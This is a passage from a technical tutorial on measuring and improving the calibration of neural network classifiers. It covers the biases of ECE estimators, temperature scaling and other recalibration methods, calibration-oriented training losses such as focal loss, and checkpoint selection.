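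But this interval doesn't show whether the model is miscalibrated. As Roelofs and colleagues explain, resampling can estimate the variance of the ECE but not its bias. Even a perfectly calibrated model would normally get an interval above zero, because its ECE is positive in almost every resample.

A simulation can test this more directly. We keep the model's confidences, mark each prediction as right with a probability equal to its confidence, and compute the ECE. Repeating this many times shows the range of ECEs a calibrated model would get with the same confidences and bins. In the three-bin example, the ECE would average about 0.015 and rarely exceed 0.03, so the observed 0.06 reflects real miscalibration. The gaps between confidence and accuracy in the three bins are 1.4, 1.9 and 5.2 times the standard errors of the accuracies, so only the most confident predictions are clearly overconfident.

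### Errors that bins hide

Binning can also understate the error. Suppose one bin covers confidences from 0.6 to 0.8. Half its predictions have confidence 0.62 and are right 72% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.78 and are right 68% of the time. Confidence differs from accuracy by 0.10 in each half, but the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so its gap is zero.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the binned calibration error is never larger than the true error, but it can be far smaller. For any set of bins and a model whose outputs vary continuously, they construct a problem in which the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49. Within each bin, the model's outputs are too high for half of the inputs and too low for the other half, so the errors cancel.

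To see whether this matters in practice, they recalibrated an ImageNet classifier with an accuracy of 64.3% and measured its calibration error with different numbers of equal-mass bins. With 15 bins, the error appeared to be about 0.02. With more bins, the estimate was at least twice as high, and they found a similar rise on CIFAR-10. They conclude that earlier papers had reported recalibrated models as better calibrated than those models were. Smaller bins are also noisier, and noise alone can raise the estimate, so a rise like this is evidence of miscalibration that fewer bins had hidden only if it is larger than chance would produce.

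The number of bins is therefore a compromise, because wide bins hide errors and narrow ones add noise. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number grows with the sample size, but it also depends on the distribution of the confidences and on the true calibration curve, which is what we are trying to measure.

ECE can also change sharply when the predictions barely change. Suppose 100 predictions have confidence 0.799 and are right 90% of the time, and another 100 have confidence 0.801 and are right 70% of the time. If a bin boundary lies at 0.8, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.101 in both bins, so the ECE is 0.101. If the first group's confidence rises by 0.002, all 200 predictions share a bin with an accuracy of 80%, and the ECE drops to 0.001.

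Removing the bins doesn't solve this problem. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) gives an example with two equally common inputs, one always in the first class and the other always in the second. A model that gives both inputs a 0.5 probability of being in the first class is perfectly calibrated. If those probabilities move slightly towards the correct classes, say to 0.501 and 0.499, each input forms its own group, where the class is certain. The true ECE then jumps from 0 to 0.499, although the predictions have improved. In the paper's experiments on real image classifiers, however, binned ECE closely tracked a smoothed version that has no such jumps, so the jumps may be rare in practice.

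### Correcting the bias

For squared gaps, we can subtract the part that chance contributes. Two papers by meteorologists published this correction in 2012, and Kumar and colleagues analyse it for machine learning. If acc(b) is the accuracy in a bin with n(b) predictions, the debiased estimate is

Σ_b (n(b)/N) [ (conf(b) − acc(b))² − acc(b)(1 − acc(b)) / (n(b) − 1) ]

The subtracted term is an unbiased estimate of the variance of the bin's accuracy. In the three-bin example, the correction lowers the squared error from 0.0037 to 0.0031, and its square root from 0.061 to 0.056. The effect is larger in small bins. If 16 of 20 predictions with confidence 0.8 are right, the gap is zero and the bin's term is −0.008. These negative terms offset the positive terms that chance produces in other bins. If the total is negative, we report it as zero.

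Kumar and colleagues prove that for a model with B distinct outputs, the number of examples needed for a given relative precision grows in proportion to B without the correction and in proportion to √B with it. They checked this on CIFAR-10 by drawing samples from 7,000 held-out images and comparing the estimates with the error on all 7,000. The debiased estimates were much closer than the uncorrected ones, especially with small samples or many bins. The correction removes only the noise, so errors that cancel within a bin stay hidden. For absolute gaps, they offer only a heuristic version of the correction.

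Roelofs and colleagues propose using the data to choose the number of bins instead. Their method, ECE-sweep, starts with two equal-mass bins and keeps adding bins as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. It assumes that a more confident prediction is at least as likely to be right as a less confident one, so a dip in accuracy suggests the bins have become too small.

They tested the estimators on simulated predictions based on ten image classifiers, so that they knew the true error. Equal-mass bins consistently had less bias than equal-width ones. The average size of the bias was 31% lower for ECE-sweep than for the debiased estimator, but the debiased estimator did better on perfectly calibrated models.

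They also used each measure to choose between three recalibration methods for each of the ten classifiers. ECE-sweep led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error for seven classifiers, and the standard ECE did for three. They suggest that bias may have affected the conclusions of earlier papers, including Guo and colleagues'. However, accuracy rises with confidence in all the curves they simulated from, which favours ECE-sweep because it assumes this. If a network's accuracy really dipped over some range of confidence, the sweep would stop early and leave wide bins.

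### Smoothing instead of binning

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace the bins with a Gaussian kernel of width σ. The kernel spreads each prediction's residual, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability, over nearby probabilities. It reflects at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside that range. The smooth ECE is the total absolute value of the smoothed residuals, divided by the number of predictions.

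The method sets the width σ equal to the resulting smooth ECE, so σ isn't an arbitrary choice like the number of bins. Lane notes that a binary search finds this value efficiently and that the bootstrap can provide an interval. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that the measure is consistent with the theory behind the smooth calibration error, so small changes in the predictions can't change it abruptly.

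The drawback of smooth ECE is that nearby errors cancel. For the predictions of 0.799 and 0.801, it is close to zero both before and after the shift. That is reasonable if we call a model nearly calibrated whenever a tiny change would make it calibrated, but a user who takes 0.799 literally would still be wrong by 0.101.

The same kernel can draw a reliability diagram without bins. At each probability t, the curve shows a weighted average of the outcomes:

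μ(t) = Σᵢ K(t, fᵢ) yᵢ / Σᵢ K(t, fᵢ)

where fᵢ is the predicted probability, yᵢ the outcome and K the kernel. Błasiok and Nakkiran provide a Python package, relplot, that draws this diagram and computes the measure. The smoothed curve doesn't always change the picture. In *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026), a smoothed diagram with a width of 0.1 mostly agreed with the binned one.

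### Estimating the error by recalibration

A method that corrects a model's probabilities can also measure how wrong they were. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) develops this idea. We fit a recalibration function g on the evaluation data, then average the distance |g(f) − f| between the corrected predictions g(f) and the original predictions f. The binned ECE is essentially the special case in which g is constant within each bin. A smoother g avoids the choice of bins, but it also fits the noise in the evaluation data, which again inflates the estimate.

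*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) avoids the inflation by fitting g on some of the examples and computing the error on the others. It starts from the theorem in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that the calibration error is the amount by which the best relabelling would reduce the loss. Cross-entropy gives a calibration error in KL divergence, and the Brier score gives one in squared distance. No single proper loss gives the absolute distance used in ECE, so *V-ECE* lets the loss depend on the model's original prediction.

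With two classes, the resulting calculation is simple. Let f be the predicted probability of the first class and y the outcome, 1 if that class occurs and 0 otherwise. Each held-out example contributes

y − f if g(f) is above f

f − y if g(f) is below f

and V-ECE is the average contribution. Suppose the model predicts 0.8 for a group in which the class occurs 70% of the time. If g lowers the prediction, whether to 0.75 or to 0.4, the average contribution is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, the true error. If g wrongly raises it, the average is −0.1. The function g therefore only has to get the direction right, and a mistake can only lower the expected result. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the expected result is zero whatever g does.

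On average, V-ECE is thus a lower bound on the true error, though the estimate from a single sample can be too high. Berta and colleagues round negative estimates up to zero, which slightly weakens this guarantee when the true error is no larger than the noise.

No unbiased estimator of the ECE exists. If a model always predicts 0.5 and the true frequency of the class is θ, its ECE is |θ − 0.5|. With n labels, the expected value of any estimator is a polynomial in θ of degree at most n. A polynomial is smooth, while |θ − 0.5| has a corner at 0.5, so the two can't be equal for every θ. The squared gap (θ − 0.5)² is a polynomial, which is why the debiased estimator can remove the bias when estimating it.

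The same procedure splits the error into overconfidence and underconfidence. For two classes, the overconfident part is the average amount by which the favoured class's probability is too high, counting zero where it is too low. The underconfident part is the reverse, and the two add up to the ECE. In the three-bin example, all the error is overconfidence. If a model were overconfident by 0.1 on half of its predictions and underconfident by 0.1 on the rest, its average confidence would equal its accuracy, but each part would be 0.05. With more than two classes, the split applies only to the top class.

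The total error, unlike the split, extends to the whole probability vector. For many classes, V-ECE can estimate the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies, which is twice the total variation distance between them. The vectors don't need to be binned, because g can be any classifier that takes the predicted probabilities as input. By default, Berta and colleagues fit a temperature first and then add a correction from gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees.

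### How V-ECE compares with other estimators

Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE on 176 two-class and 168 multi-class models for tabular data from the CalArena benchmark. Nobody knows the true calibration error of a real model, so they fitted a separate model to the real outcomes, treated its probabilities as the truth and drew new labels from them.

V-ECE estimated all three calibration errors more accurately than the other four multi-class estimators. The only multi-class estimator from earlier work, which uses kernel smoothing, overestimated the error almost every time. With two classes, V-ECE was among the most accurate of 17 estimators. For the absolute error, a version that used beta calibration, a simpler recalibration function, was slightly more accurate than the default. The paper's main text and detailed results are inconsistent about whether V-ECE is more accurate than the debiased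 estimator for the squared error.

Estimators that fit and evaluate on the same data tended to overestimate the calibration error, while V-ECE tended to underestimate it. For the absolute error with two classes, most of the same-data estimators were too high in more than two thirds of the trials, compared with about a third at most for the versions of V-ECE. V-ECE was typically about 84% of the true absolute error with two classes and about 70% with more. For squared errors, it was typically less than half the true value, because g then has to estimate the correct probability, not just the direction of the error. A V-ECE of zero is therefore weak evidence of perfect calibration, particularly for squared errors.

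V-ECE is not always the best choice for ranking models. When Berta and colleagues ordered the eight models for each dataset by their absolute calibration error, V-ECE gave the best order for multi-class tasks, but smooth ECE gave a better one than V-ECE for two-class tasks. An estimator that overstates the error of all the models by a similar amount doesn't change their order.

V-ECE is also much slower. The default version fits 40 sets of trees and takes about two seconds per 1,000 examples on a laptop, while binned ECE takes a fraction of a millisecond. That is fast enough for a final evaluation but inconvenient at every training step. The accuracy figures may not carry over to deep networks, because the tests included no image classifiers or language models and the assumed truth came from a fitted model that may not reproduce real miscalibration.

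*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (Gruber, 2024) defines calibration errors from proper losses. It then uses a measure of risk to compare estimators of the squared calibration error, which does not require an artificial truth.

### Reporting ECE with accuracy and a proper loss

Even a perfect estimate of the ECE would not show whether a model is useful, since a constant forecast can have an ECE of zero. We can often identify such a forecast by its low accuracy, but not always. Suppose we keep all the answers from the three-bin example and change only the confidences. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat the predictions in each bin as identical and score the confidence in each answer against whether the answer was right.

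| Confidences in the three bins | ECE | Accuracy | Cross-entropy (nats) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.75, 0.97 (original) | 0.06 | 76% | 0.514 | 0.162 |
| 0.76, 0.76, 0.76 | 0 | 76% | 0.551 | 0.182 |
| 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 | 0 | 76% | 0.484 | 0.158 |

The second row replaces every confidence with the overall accuracy. This removes the calibration error, but the user can no longer tell an answer that is right half the time from one that is right 90% of the time. The third row also has an ECE of zero but keeps this information. Accuracy and ECE are the same in both rows, and only the proper losses differ. Both ECEs are exactly zero because the new confidences are computed from the same 1,000 predictions used to evaluate them. On new data, both would be slightly above zero by chance.

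A proper loss can't replace the ECE either, because it combines calibration with refinement. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) recommends plotting calibration together with sharpness, which here measures how well the predictions separate the outcomes. In the paper, smooth ECE diagrams for the same recalibration methods still revealed the problem with one method, but they made it much harder to compare histogram binning with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function. The two methods differ in how much sharpness they give up for calibration, which a reliability diagram doesn't show.

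## Correcting the probabilities after or during training

Temperature scaling divides all of a network's logits by one number, fitted on held-out data. It often removes most of the network's calibration error without changing any of its answers. More flexible corrections can do better, but they need more data or careful regularisation, and some of them reduce accuracy. Another approach is to change the training loss so that the network becomes less overconfident. Networks trained this way usually have a lower ECE before temperature scaling, but experiments have given conflicting results on whether this advantage remains afterwards.

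### One set of logits at four temperatures

Temperature scaling inserts a positive number T, the temperature, into the softmax:

q(k) = exp(z(k)/T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)/T)

Suppose a network gives an image logits of 2.0 for cat, 4.4 for chicken and 0.6 for dog. Dividing them by a temperature of 2 gives 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3, the logits in the earlier worked example. The softmax confidence in "chicken" falls from 0.90 to 0.69.

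| Temperature | Cat | Chicken | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.991 | 0.0005 |
| 1 (no change) | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.20 |

Accuracy can't change, because the ratio of any two classes' probabilities is

q(a)/q(b) = exp((z(a) − z(b))/T)

If class a has the larger logit, this ratio is above 1 at every positive temperature, so changing the temperature doesn't change how the classes are ranked.

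If there are more than two classes, however, temperature scaling can change how images rank by confidence. An image with logits of 10, 9 and 0 has a confidence of 0.73, and one with logits of 2, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.79. At a temperature of 2 these become 0.62 and 0.58, reversing their order. If a hospital sends its classifier's least confident cases to a doctor, temperature scaling may therefore change which cases the doctor sees.

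### Why held-out cross-entropy sets the temperature

We choose the temperature using held-out examples because the network misclassifies them at about the rate we expect on new data, so excessive confidence raises the loss. Accuracy can't be used to choose it because accuracy is the same at every temperature. Training loss doesn't work either once the network classifies all its training examples correctly, because larger logits then always lower that loss and the best temperature would be as close to zero as possible.

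Suppose a two-class network gets 90% of its held-out examples right, and the winning logit is always 4 above the other. Its confidence is 0.982 and its held-out cross-entropy is 0.418 nats. The loss is lowest when the confidence is 0.9, which corresponds to a difference of 2.2 between the logits. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 4/2.2, or about 1.8, gives that difference and lowers the loss to 0.325 nats.

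Cross-entropy suits this task because it is strictly proper and temperature scaling leaves the refinement error alone, so any fall in the expected loss is a fall in calibration error. The fit is also easy. Written in terms of α = 1/T, the loss on an example with correct class y is

−αz(y) + ln Σₖ exp(αz(k))

which is convex in α, so a search can't get stuck in a false minimum. Guo and colleagues needed ten iterations, which take a fraction of a second. Setting the average slope to zero gives

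average of z(y) = average of Σₖ q(k)z(k)

At the best temperature, the average logit of the correct class equals the average of all the logits weighted by the network's probabilities. Guo and colleagues prove that the temperature-scaled predictions have the highest entropy of all predictions that satisfy this condition. This equality also implies that their average entropy equals the cross-entropy on the data used to fit the temperature. In the example, both are 0.325 nats.

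Some researchers instead choose the temperature that minimizes the ECE. Mukhoti and colleagues tried temperatures up to 10 in steps of 0.1 and kept the one with the lowest validation ECE. They found that this gave lower test ECEs than fitting by cross-entropy, which isn't surprising because they selected the temperature using the same metric. Cross-entropy is safer for a user who needs the whole probability vector, because the usual ECE measures calibration only for the top class.

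### Corrections with more freedom

Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for an older type of classifier, applies to two classes. It turns a logit z into the probability 1/(1 + exp(−(az + b))), where a and b are fitted by minimising cross-entropy on held-out data. The number a plays the same role as 1/T in temperature scaling, and b shifts every prediction towards one class. This shift helps if the network predicts one class too often, but it can change the predicted class when the logit is near zero. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, a logit of 0.3 becomes −0.2, which changes the prediction to the other class. Platt scaling seldom overfits because it fits only two numbers. The greater risk is that the correct mapping from logits to probabilities isn't an S-curve.

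Histogram binning replaces each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin and makes no assumption about the shape of the calibration curve. With 20 validation examples in a bin and a true frequency of 0.8, the standard error of the replacement is 0.09, so the correction may add more error than it removes. Wider bins reduce this noise but assign the same probability to examples to which the network gave different probabilities, which can raise the refinement error.

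Isotonic regression chooses the bins from the data, subject to the rule that a higher prediction never gets a lower corrected probability. It starts with each example's outcome and averages neighbours that break the rule. Suppose predictions of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 have outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third outcomes are in the wrong order, so the method averages them, and the corrected probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. A new example with a prediction of 0.85 would get a probability of 1, and if the class did not occur, its cross-entropy would be infinite. With few validation examples, this kind of overfitting is common at the two ends of the range.

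Vector and matrix scaling extend Platt scaling to K classes. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and shift, so it fits 2K parameters. Matrix scaling replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where W is a full K × K matrix, so the correction for "cat" can also depend on the logit for "dog". It fits K² + K parameters, which is 110 for 10 classes, 10,100 for 100 classes and about a million for 1,000 classes. Both methods include temperature scaling as a special case, so with unlimited validation data they could never do worse than temperature scaling.

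### The 2017 comparison

Guo and colleagues compared these methods on image and text classifiers. The results for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, with 5,000 validation images for fitting, were:

| Correction | ECE | Test error | Cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 27.8% | 1.50 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.3% | 27.8% | 1.04 |
| Vector scaling | 1.3% | 27.8% | 1.05 |
| Histogram binning | 2.7% | 34.8% | 1.44 |
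| Isotonic regression | 5.0% | 28.4% | 1.21 |
| Matrix scaling | 25.5% | 38.8% | 2.56 |

Matrix scaling had about twice as many parameters as there were validation images, and it made the network worse calibrated and less accurate. On ImageNet it failed to converge. Vector scaling learned nearly the same multiplier for every class, so it was close to temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues concluded that the miscalibration of these networks was essentially one-dimensional.

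Histogram binning lowered ECE, but it raised the error rate by seven percentage points and barely improved the cross-entropy. This happened because the method handles multiple classes by correcting each one separately, as a yes-or-no problem, and then rescaling the results to sum to one. The class with the highest original probability may not have the highest corrected probability, and the corrections are noisy because there are only about 50 validation images per class. On ImageNet, the same procedure raised one network's error from 22.6% to 48.3% while lowering its ECE.

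Guo and colleagues state that temperature scaling outperformed every other method on the vision tasks, but their results include exceptions. On photographs of 196 types of car, for instance, histogram binning reached an ECE of 1.74%, against 2.35% for temperature scaling. Differences this small may be noise or an effect of the bins, but the large improvement over no correction appears on nearly every dataset they tried.

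### The CalArena benchmark

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison, shows where one temperature is too simple. It uses the saved predictions of trained models in 1,791 experiments, each pairing a model with a dataset. It fits dozens of corrections to the validation predictions and compares them on the test predictions. All but 41 of the experiments use tabular data, such as medical or financial records.

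The ranking is based on how much each method lowers the Brier score. A correction can't reduce the refinement error, so any improvement must come from better calibration. A method that erases useful distinctions between predictions increases the refinement error, which worsens its score. Each method's win rate is the share of its competitors that it beats, averaged over the experiments, and the uncorrected model is included as a competitor.

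| Task | Experiments | Leading methods |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes, tabular | 1,146 | Spline calibration, quadratic scaling, beta calibration |
| Two classes, images | 13 | Platt scaling |
| More classes, tabular | 604 | Structured matrix scaling, spline calibration |
| More classes, images | 20 | Structured matrix scaling, structured vector scaling |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 8 | Ensemble temperature scaling |

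Several of the best-performing methods are closely related to Platt scaling. Quadratic scaling adds a term in z², and beta calibration puts separate weights on ln p and ln(1 − p), where p is the original probability. Spline calibration fits a smooth curve with a penalty for bending. Ensemble temperature scaling uses fitted weights to average the temperature-scaled prediction, the original prediction and equal probabilities for all classes, so it also leaves every predicted class unchanged.

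Structured matrix scaling uses the same matrix as ordinary matrix scaling, but penalises the shifts, the diagonal numbers and the off-diagonal numbers separately. The strength of each penalty depends on the number of classes and validation examples. Structured matrix scaling had a win rate of about 0.95 on the 20 image experiments with several classes, while ordinary matrix scaling did little better than a single temperature across the multi-class benchmarks. Matrix scaling therefore failed in 2017 because it was fitted without suitable regularisation, and its extra freedom can be useful. On ImageNet, a matrix would have been too slow to fit, and plain temperature scaling was still among the best methods.

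Binning methods scored well on ECE but often had a worse Brier score than the uncorrected model. Correcting each class separately worked with three or four classes but did worse than other methods as the number of classes grew. On ImageNet, every per-class method except Platt scaling made the model worse.

The win rate measures how often a method wins, not by how much. For two-class models on older tabular benchmarks, the best correction had a win rate of about 0.6, against 0.5 for no correction, so there was little to gain. For image classifiers, no correction had a win rate below 0.2, and almost any sensible correction helped. Structured matrix scaling had the best average win rate for several classes, and quadratic scaling had the best for two. Berta and colleagues invented both methods, so an independent comparison would be useful. They also ran every method with fixed settings, and some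 of the methods that did worse might improve with tuning.

For an image classifier, it makes sense to start with temperature scaling and switch to a structured method only if doing so lowers the cross-entropy or Brier score on held-out examples that were not used to fit either method.

### Label smoothing

Training can also be made to stop short of certainty. Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others with

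target(k) = (1 − ε) × label(k) + ε/K

With ten classes and ε = 0.1, label smoothing gives the correct class a target of 0.91 and every other class 0.01. The loss is lowest when the prediction equals this target, which happens when the correct logit is ln 91, or about 4.5, above the rest. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as this gap grows, so training keeps enlarging the logits. If the network raised its confidence from 0.91 to 0.99, its ordinary cross-entropy would fall from 0.094 to 0.010 nats, but its smoothed loss would rise from 0.50 to 0.62. People who use label smoothing therefore accept a higher training cross-entropy in the hope of better probabilities on new data.

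Label smoothing isn't a proper loss for the original labels. With unlimited data, a network would learn the smoothed version of the true probabilities, so a true probability of 0.99 would become 0.90. Label smoothing can improve calibration when this bias towards lower confidence offsets the overconfidence from fitting a finite training set.

### Focal loss

Focal loss, originally a method for object detection, multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes confident in the correct class. If q is the probability of the correct class,

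focal loss = −(1 − q)^γ ln q

where γ is a number chosen before training. Mukhoti and colleagues differentiate this and find that the gradient for the last layer's weights equals the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

g(q) = (1 − q)^γ − γq(1 − q)^(γ−1) ln q

With γ = 3, the multiplier is 1.29 at q = 0.1, about 1 at q = 0.25, 0.38 at q = 0.5 and 0.004 at q = 0.9. Focal loss therefore has a larger gradient than cross-entropy on examples the network gets badly wrong, and almost no gradient on examples it already gets right with high confidence. This slows the growth of the weights late in training. With a γ of 7 or more, the gradient vanishes at around q = 0.5, when the answer is still in doubt, and training fails.

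Mukhoti and colleagues also connect the loss to entropy. For γ of at least 1, Bernoulli's inequality says that (1 − q)^γ is at least 1 − γq, so

focal loss ≥ −ln q + γq ln q ≥ −ln q − γH

where H is the entropy of the whole prediction. The second step holds because −q ln q is one of the terms in H, and none of them is negative. Since −ln q is the KL divergence from the label to the prediction, focal loss is an upper bound on that divergence minus γ times the entropy, a quantity that rewards less certain predictions.

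The bound explains less than it seems to, because it can be far below the focal loss. For a two-class prediction of 0.9 and γ = 3, the focal loss is 0.0001 and the lower bound is −0.87, so minimising the loss need not change the bound much. The gradient factor is a more direct explanation.

Focal loss isn't proper either. If a class has a true probability of 0.9, the expected focal loss with γ = 3 is lowest at a prediction of about 0.65. When each training image has a single label, the loss is still lowest when the network is certain of that label, as Mukhoti and colleagues note, but the network approaches certainty more slowly. The loss's tendency towards underconfidence can offset the network's tendency to overfit, but it can also overcorrect. On a set of film reviews, γ = 3 raised the ECE from 7.4% to 16.1%, and the best temperature was 0.5, which means the network was underconfident and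 its logits needed to be doubled.

Focal loss usually worked well on images. With γ = 5 for examples where q was below 0.2 and γ = 3 for the rest, a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100 had an ECE of 4.5%, compared with 17.5% for cross-entropy, and almost the same error rate.

### Training on the calibration error

We can't lower the ECE by adding it to the training loss if we compute it with ordinary bins. A small change in confidence usually leaves a prediction in the same bin, so the derivative of its bin membership is zero, and at a boundary the derivative doesn't exist.

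Karandikar, Cain and colleagues, in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (2021), let each prediction belong partly to several bins. The share assigned to the bin with centre ξⱼ is a softmax of −(c − ξⱼ)²/τ, where c is the confidence and τ sets how soft the bins are. With ten bins and τ = 0.001, a prediction with confidence 0.79 belongs 88% to the bin centred on 0.75 and 12% to the one centred on 0.85. These shares change smoothly with the confidence, so training can use their gradient. As τ approaches zero, the soft bins become ordinary ones.

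Their second objective uses entropy instead of bins. It rewards low entropy when the answer is right and high entropy when it is wrong. They add one of the two objectives, with an adjustable weight, to a main loss such as cross-entropy or focal loss.

On CIFAR-100, replacing cross-entropy with focal loss plus the entropy objective cut ECE from 9.10% to 1.57%, while accuracy fell from 78.7% to 78.1%. Part of the gain came from focal loss, which had an ECE of 4.66% by itself. These ECE figures average squared gaps over equal-mass bins, so they aren't comparable with those of Guo and colleagues.

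Temperature scaling reduced the cross-entropy network's ECE only to 5.36%, and it raised the best network's ECE from 1.57% to 4.15%. The temperature that minimises cross-entropy can therefore increase the top-class ECE, particularly when the network was trained on another loss. Karandikar and colleagues got a lower ECE in most cases by fitting the temperature to their soft-binned error. The gains were smaller on ImageNet. With temperature scaling, the ECE was 1.92% for the soft-binned objective and 2.17% for cross-entropy, but the soft-binned objective's accuracy was 1.1 percentage points lower.

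### Does the advantage survive temperature scaling?

A comparison of raw ECEs favours losses that hold confidence down, because a cross-entropy network has an error that one number could fix. Wang, Feng and Zhang, in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), therefore compared training losses before and after temperature scaling. Each figure is an average ECE over five training runs:

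| Training loss | CIFAR-10, before | After | CIFAR-100, before | After | 20 Newsgroups, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.4% | 0.95% | 19.5% | 1.35% | 20.8% | 3.1% |
| Label smoothing | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.3% | 1.37% | 5.9% | 5.2% |
| Focal loss | 3.0% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.1% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Cross-entropy is the worst of the three on every dataset before the correction and the best afterwards, though its lead over label smoothing on CIFAR-100 is negligible. The exception is 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts, where a network trained with a penalty on the size of its logits finished at 2.7%.

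Wang and colleagues suggest that these losses erase information about which examples are hard. For each training image, they recorded the epoch after which the network always classified it correctly, and treated late learning as a sign of difficulty. Networks trained with cross-entropy gave easy and hard images noticeably different logits. Label smoothing compressed all the logits into a narrow range where the two groups overlapped. If the same happens on new images, refinement error rises, and no later correction can recover the lost distinctions.

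They also tried the opposite of focal loss, −(1 + q)^γ ln q, which gives more weight to examples the network already gets right. It made the networks more overconfident before any correction. After temperature scaling, their ECE was lower than with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but not on the other two datasets. A severely overconfident network can evidently still be well calibrated after a correction.

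By contrast, Mukhoti and colleagues found that their version of focal loss had a lower ECE than cross-entropy after temperature scaling in all eleven of their comparisons, although some margins were tiny, such as 1.07% against 1.09%. On CIFAR-100, the 50-layer network's ECE after scaling was 2.0% with focal loss and 3.4% with cross-entropy.

Differences in method may explain the conflict. Wang and colleagues used smaller image networks and chose the strength of each loss by its ECE on the test data before any correction. This favours strong settings, which lowered the accuracy of the focal loss networks from 64.6% to 60.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 72.9% to 59.2% on 20 Newsgroups. Someone who planned to apply temperature scaling would probably choose a weaker setting. Mukhoti and colleagues varied γ between examples and lost almost no accuracy. The evidence shows that ECE measured before temperature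 scaling is a poor way to choose between training losses, but not that cross-entropy is always best. It would be fairer to fit a temperature to each network and then compare held-out cross-entropy as well as ECE.

### Generative cross-entropy

Label smoothing and focal loss distort the probabilities even with unlimited data. Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Generative Cross-Entropy*, propose a loss that avoids this. Ordinary cross-entropy asks how probable the label is given the image. The new loss asks how probable the image is given the label, which by Bayes' theorem is proportional to the predicted probability of the label divided by its average over all images. For image i in a training batch, the loss is

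−ln [ qᵢ(yᵢ) / Σⱼ qⱼ(yᵢ) ]

where the sum runs over every image in the batch, including i. Suppose a batch of four contains one cat, to which the network gives a cat probability of 0.9. If the other three images get 0.1 each, the ratio is 0.9/1.2 and the loss is 0.29. If they get 0.5 each, the loss rises to 0.98, although the ordinary cross-entropy on the cat is 0.105 both times. The network gains nothing by raising the probability of "cat" in the same proportion on every image.

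Zhan and colleagues prove that this loss is strictly proper over the whole population if the true class probabilities are "complete", meaning that no weighted sum of them is zero for every input unless all the weights are zero. The condition matters because multiplying a class's probability by the same number on every input leaves the loss unchanged. Completeness ensures that the predictions still sum to one on every input only if all the multipliers are 1. If the true probabilities were 0.3 and 0.7 for every input, the condition would fail, and every constant prediction would have the same loss.

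The new loss had its largest advantage in the experiments with little data. With 2,000 training images from CIFAR-100, one network reached 24.4% accuracy with the new loss, compared with 14.9% with cross-entropy. With 5,000 images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, ECE fell from 23.0% to 13.2%. The new loss had the lowest ECE in five of six settings, and focal loss had the lowest in the sixth.

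Strict properness doesn't explain these gains, because cross-entropy is also strictly proper, and the guarantee doesn't extend to small training sets for either loss. Zhan and colleagues didn't apply temperature scaling because they considered their datasets too small to spare validation examples. That is a fair reason, but a few hundred held-out images and a single temperature might have closed the gap in calibration. They could not have closed the gap in accuracy, because temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted class.

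### What one temperature can't fix

A temperature fitted on one kind of data may not suit another. In the earlier two-class example, a temperature of 1.8 lowered the confidence to 0.9, which matched the accuracy. If the network is then given blurred photographs on which the logits still differ by 4 but only 70% of the answers are right, its confidence stays at 0.9, which is 20 percentage points too high. Lowering it to 0.7 would require a temperature of 4.7.

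Karandikar and colleagues confirmed on artificially corrupted CIFAR images that temperature scaling can perform poorly when the data change, as earlier studies had reported. Networks trained for calibration did better on changed data than networks trained with cross-entropy and then temperature-scaled. Focal loss was among the best on the corrupted CIFAR images, and the entropy objective did best on altered versions of ImageNet. Better results on changed data may be a stronger reason to change the training loss than the disputed gains on ordinary test data.

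A single temperature also moves all confidences in the same direction, so it can't correct a two-class model that predicts 0.6 where the true frequency is 0.5 and 0.9 where it is 0.99. A more flexible curve, such as a spline, could correct both errors.

No curve can reduce the grouping loss, because inputs that share a prediction all get the same correction. If a network has a confidence of 0.8 on every photograph but is right on 95% of daytime ones and 65% of night-time ones, the correction would have to depend on the time of day as well as the confidence.

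The same limit applies when the target is the spread of human opinion instead of a single label. Ten annotators might all call the garment in one blurred photograph a shirt, but split six to four over the garment in another. If the network gives both photographs the same logits, it will predict the same split for both at any temperature. Fitting the temperature to the annotators' votes can at best make that split right on average.

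## Choosing a checkpoint when validation loss and accuracy disagree

If a later checkpoint has higher validation accuracy but also higher validation loss than an earlier one, the extra loss may come only from overconfidence, which temperature scaling can remove. For a user who needs good probabilities, the best-supported rule is to apply temperature scaling to every checkpoint and keep the one with the lowest validation loss afterwards. A user who needs only the predicted class can choose by accuracy, but should let training finish first.

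### Four rules and how they fail

Many practitioners keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Because the loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, this checkpoint is usually a compromise between the two. If the network becomes overconfident while it is still getting better at telling the classes apart, the loss reaches its minimum too early, and the selected checkpoint lacks the later improvement.

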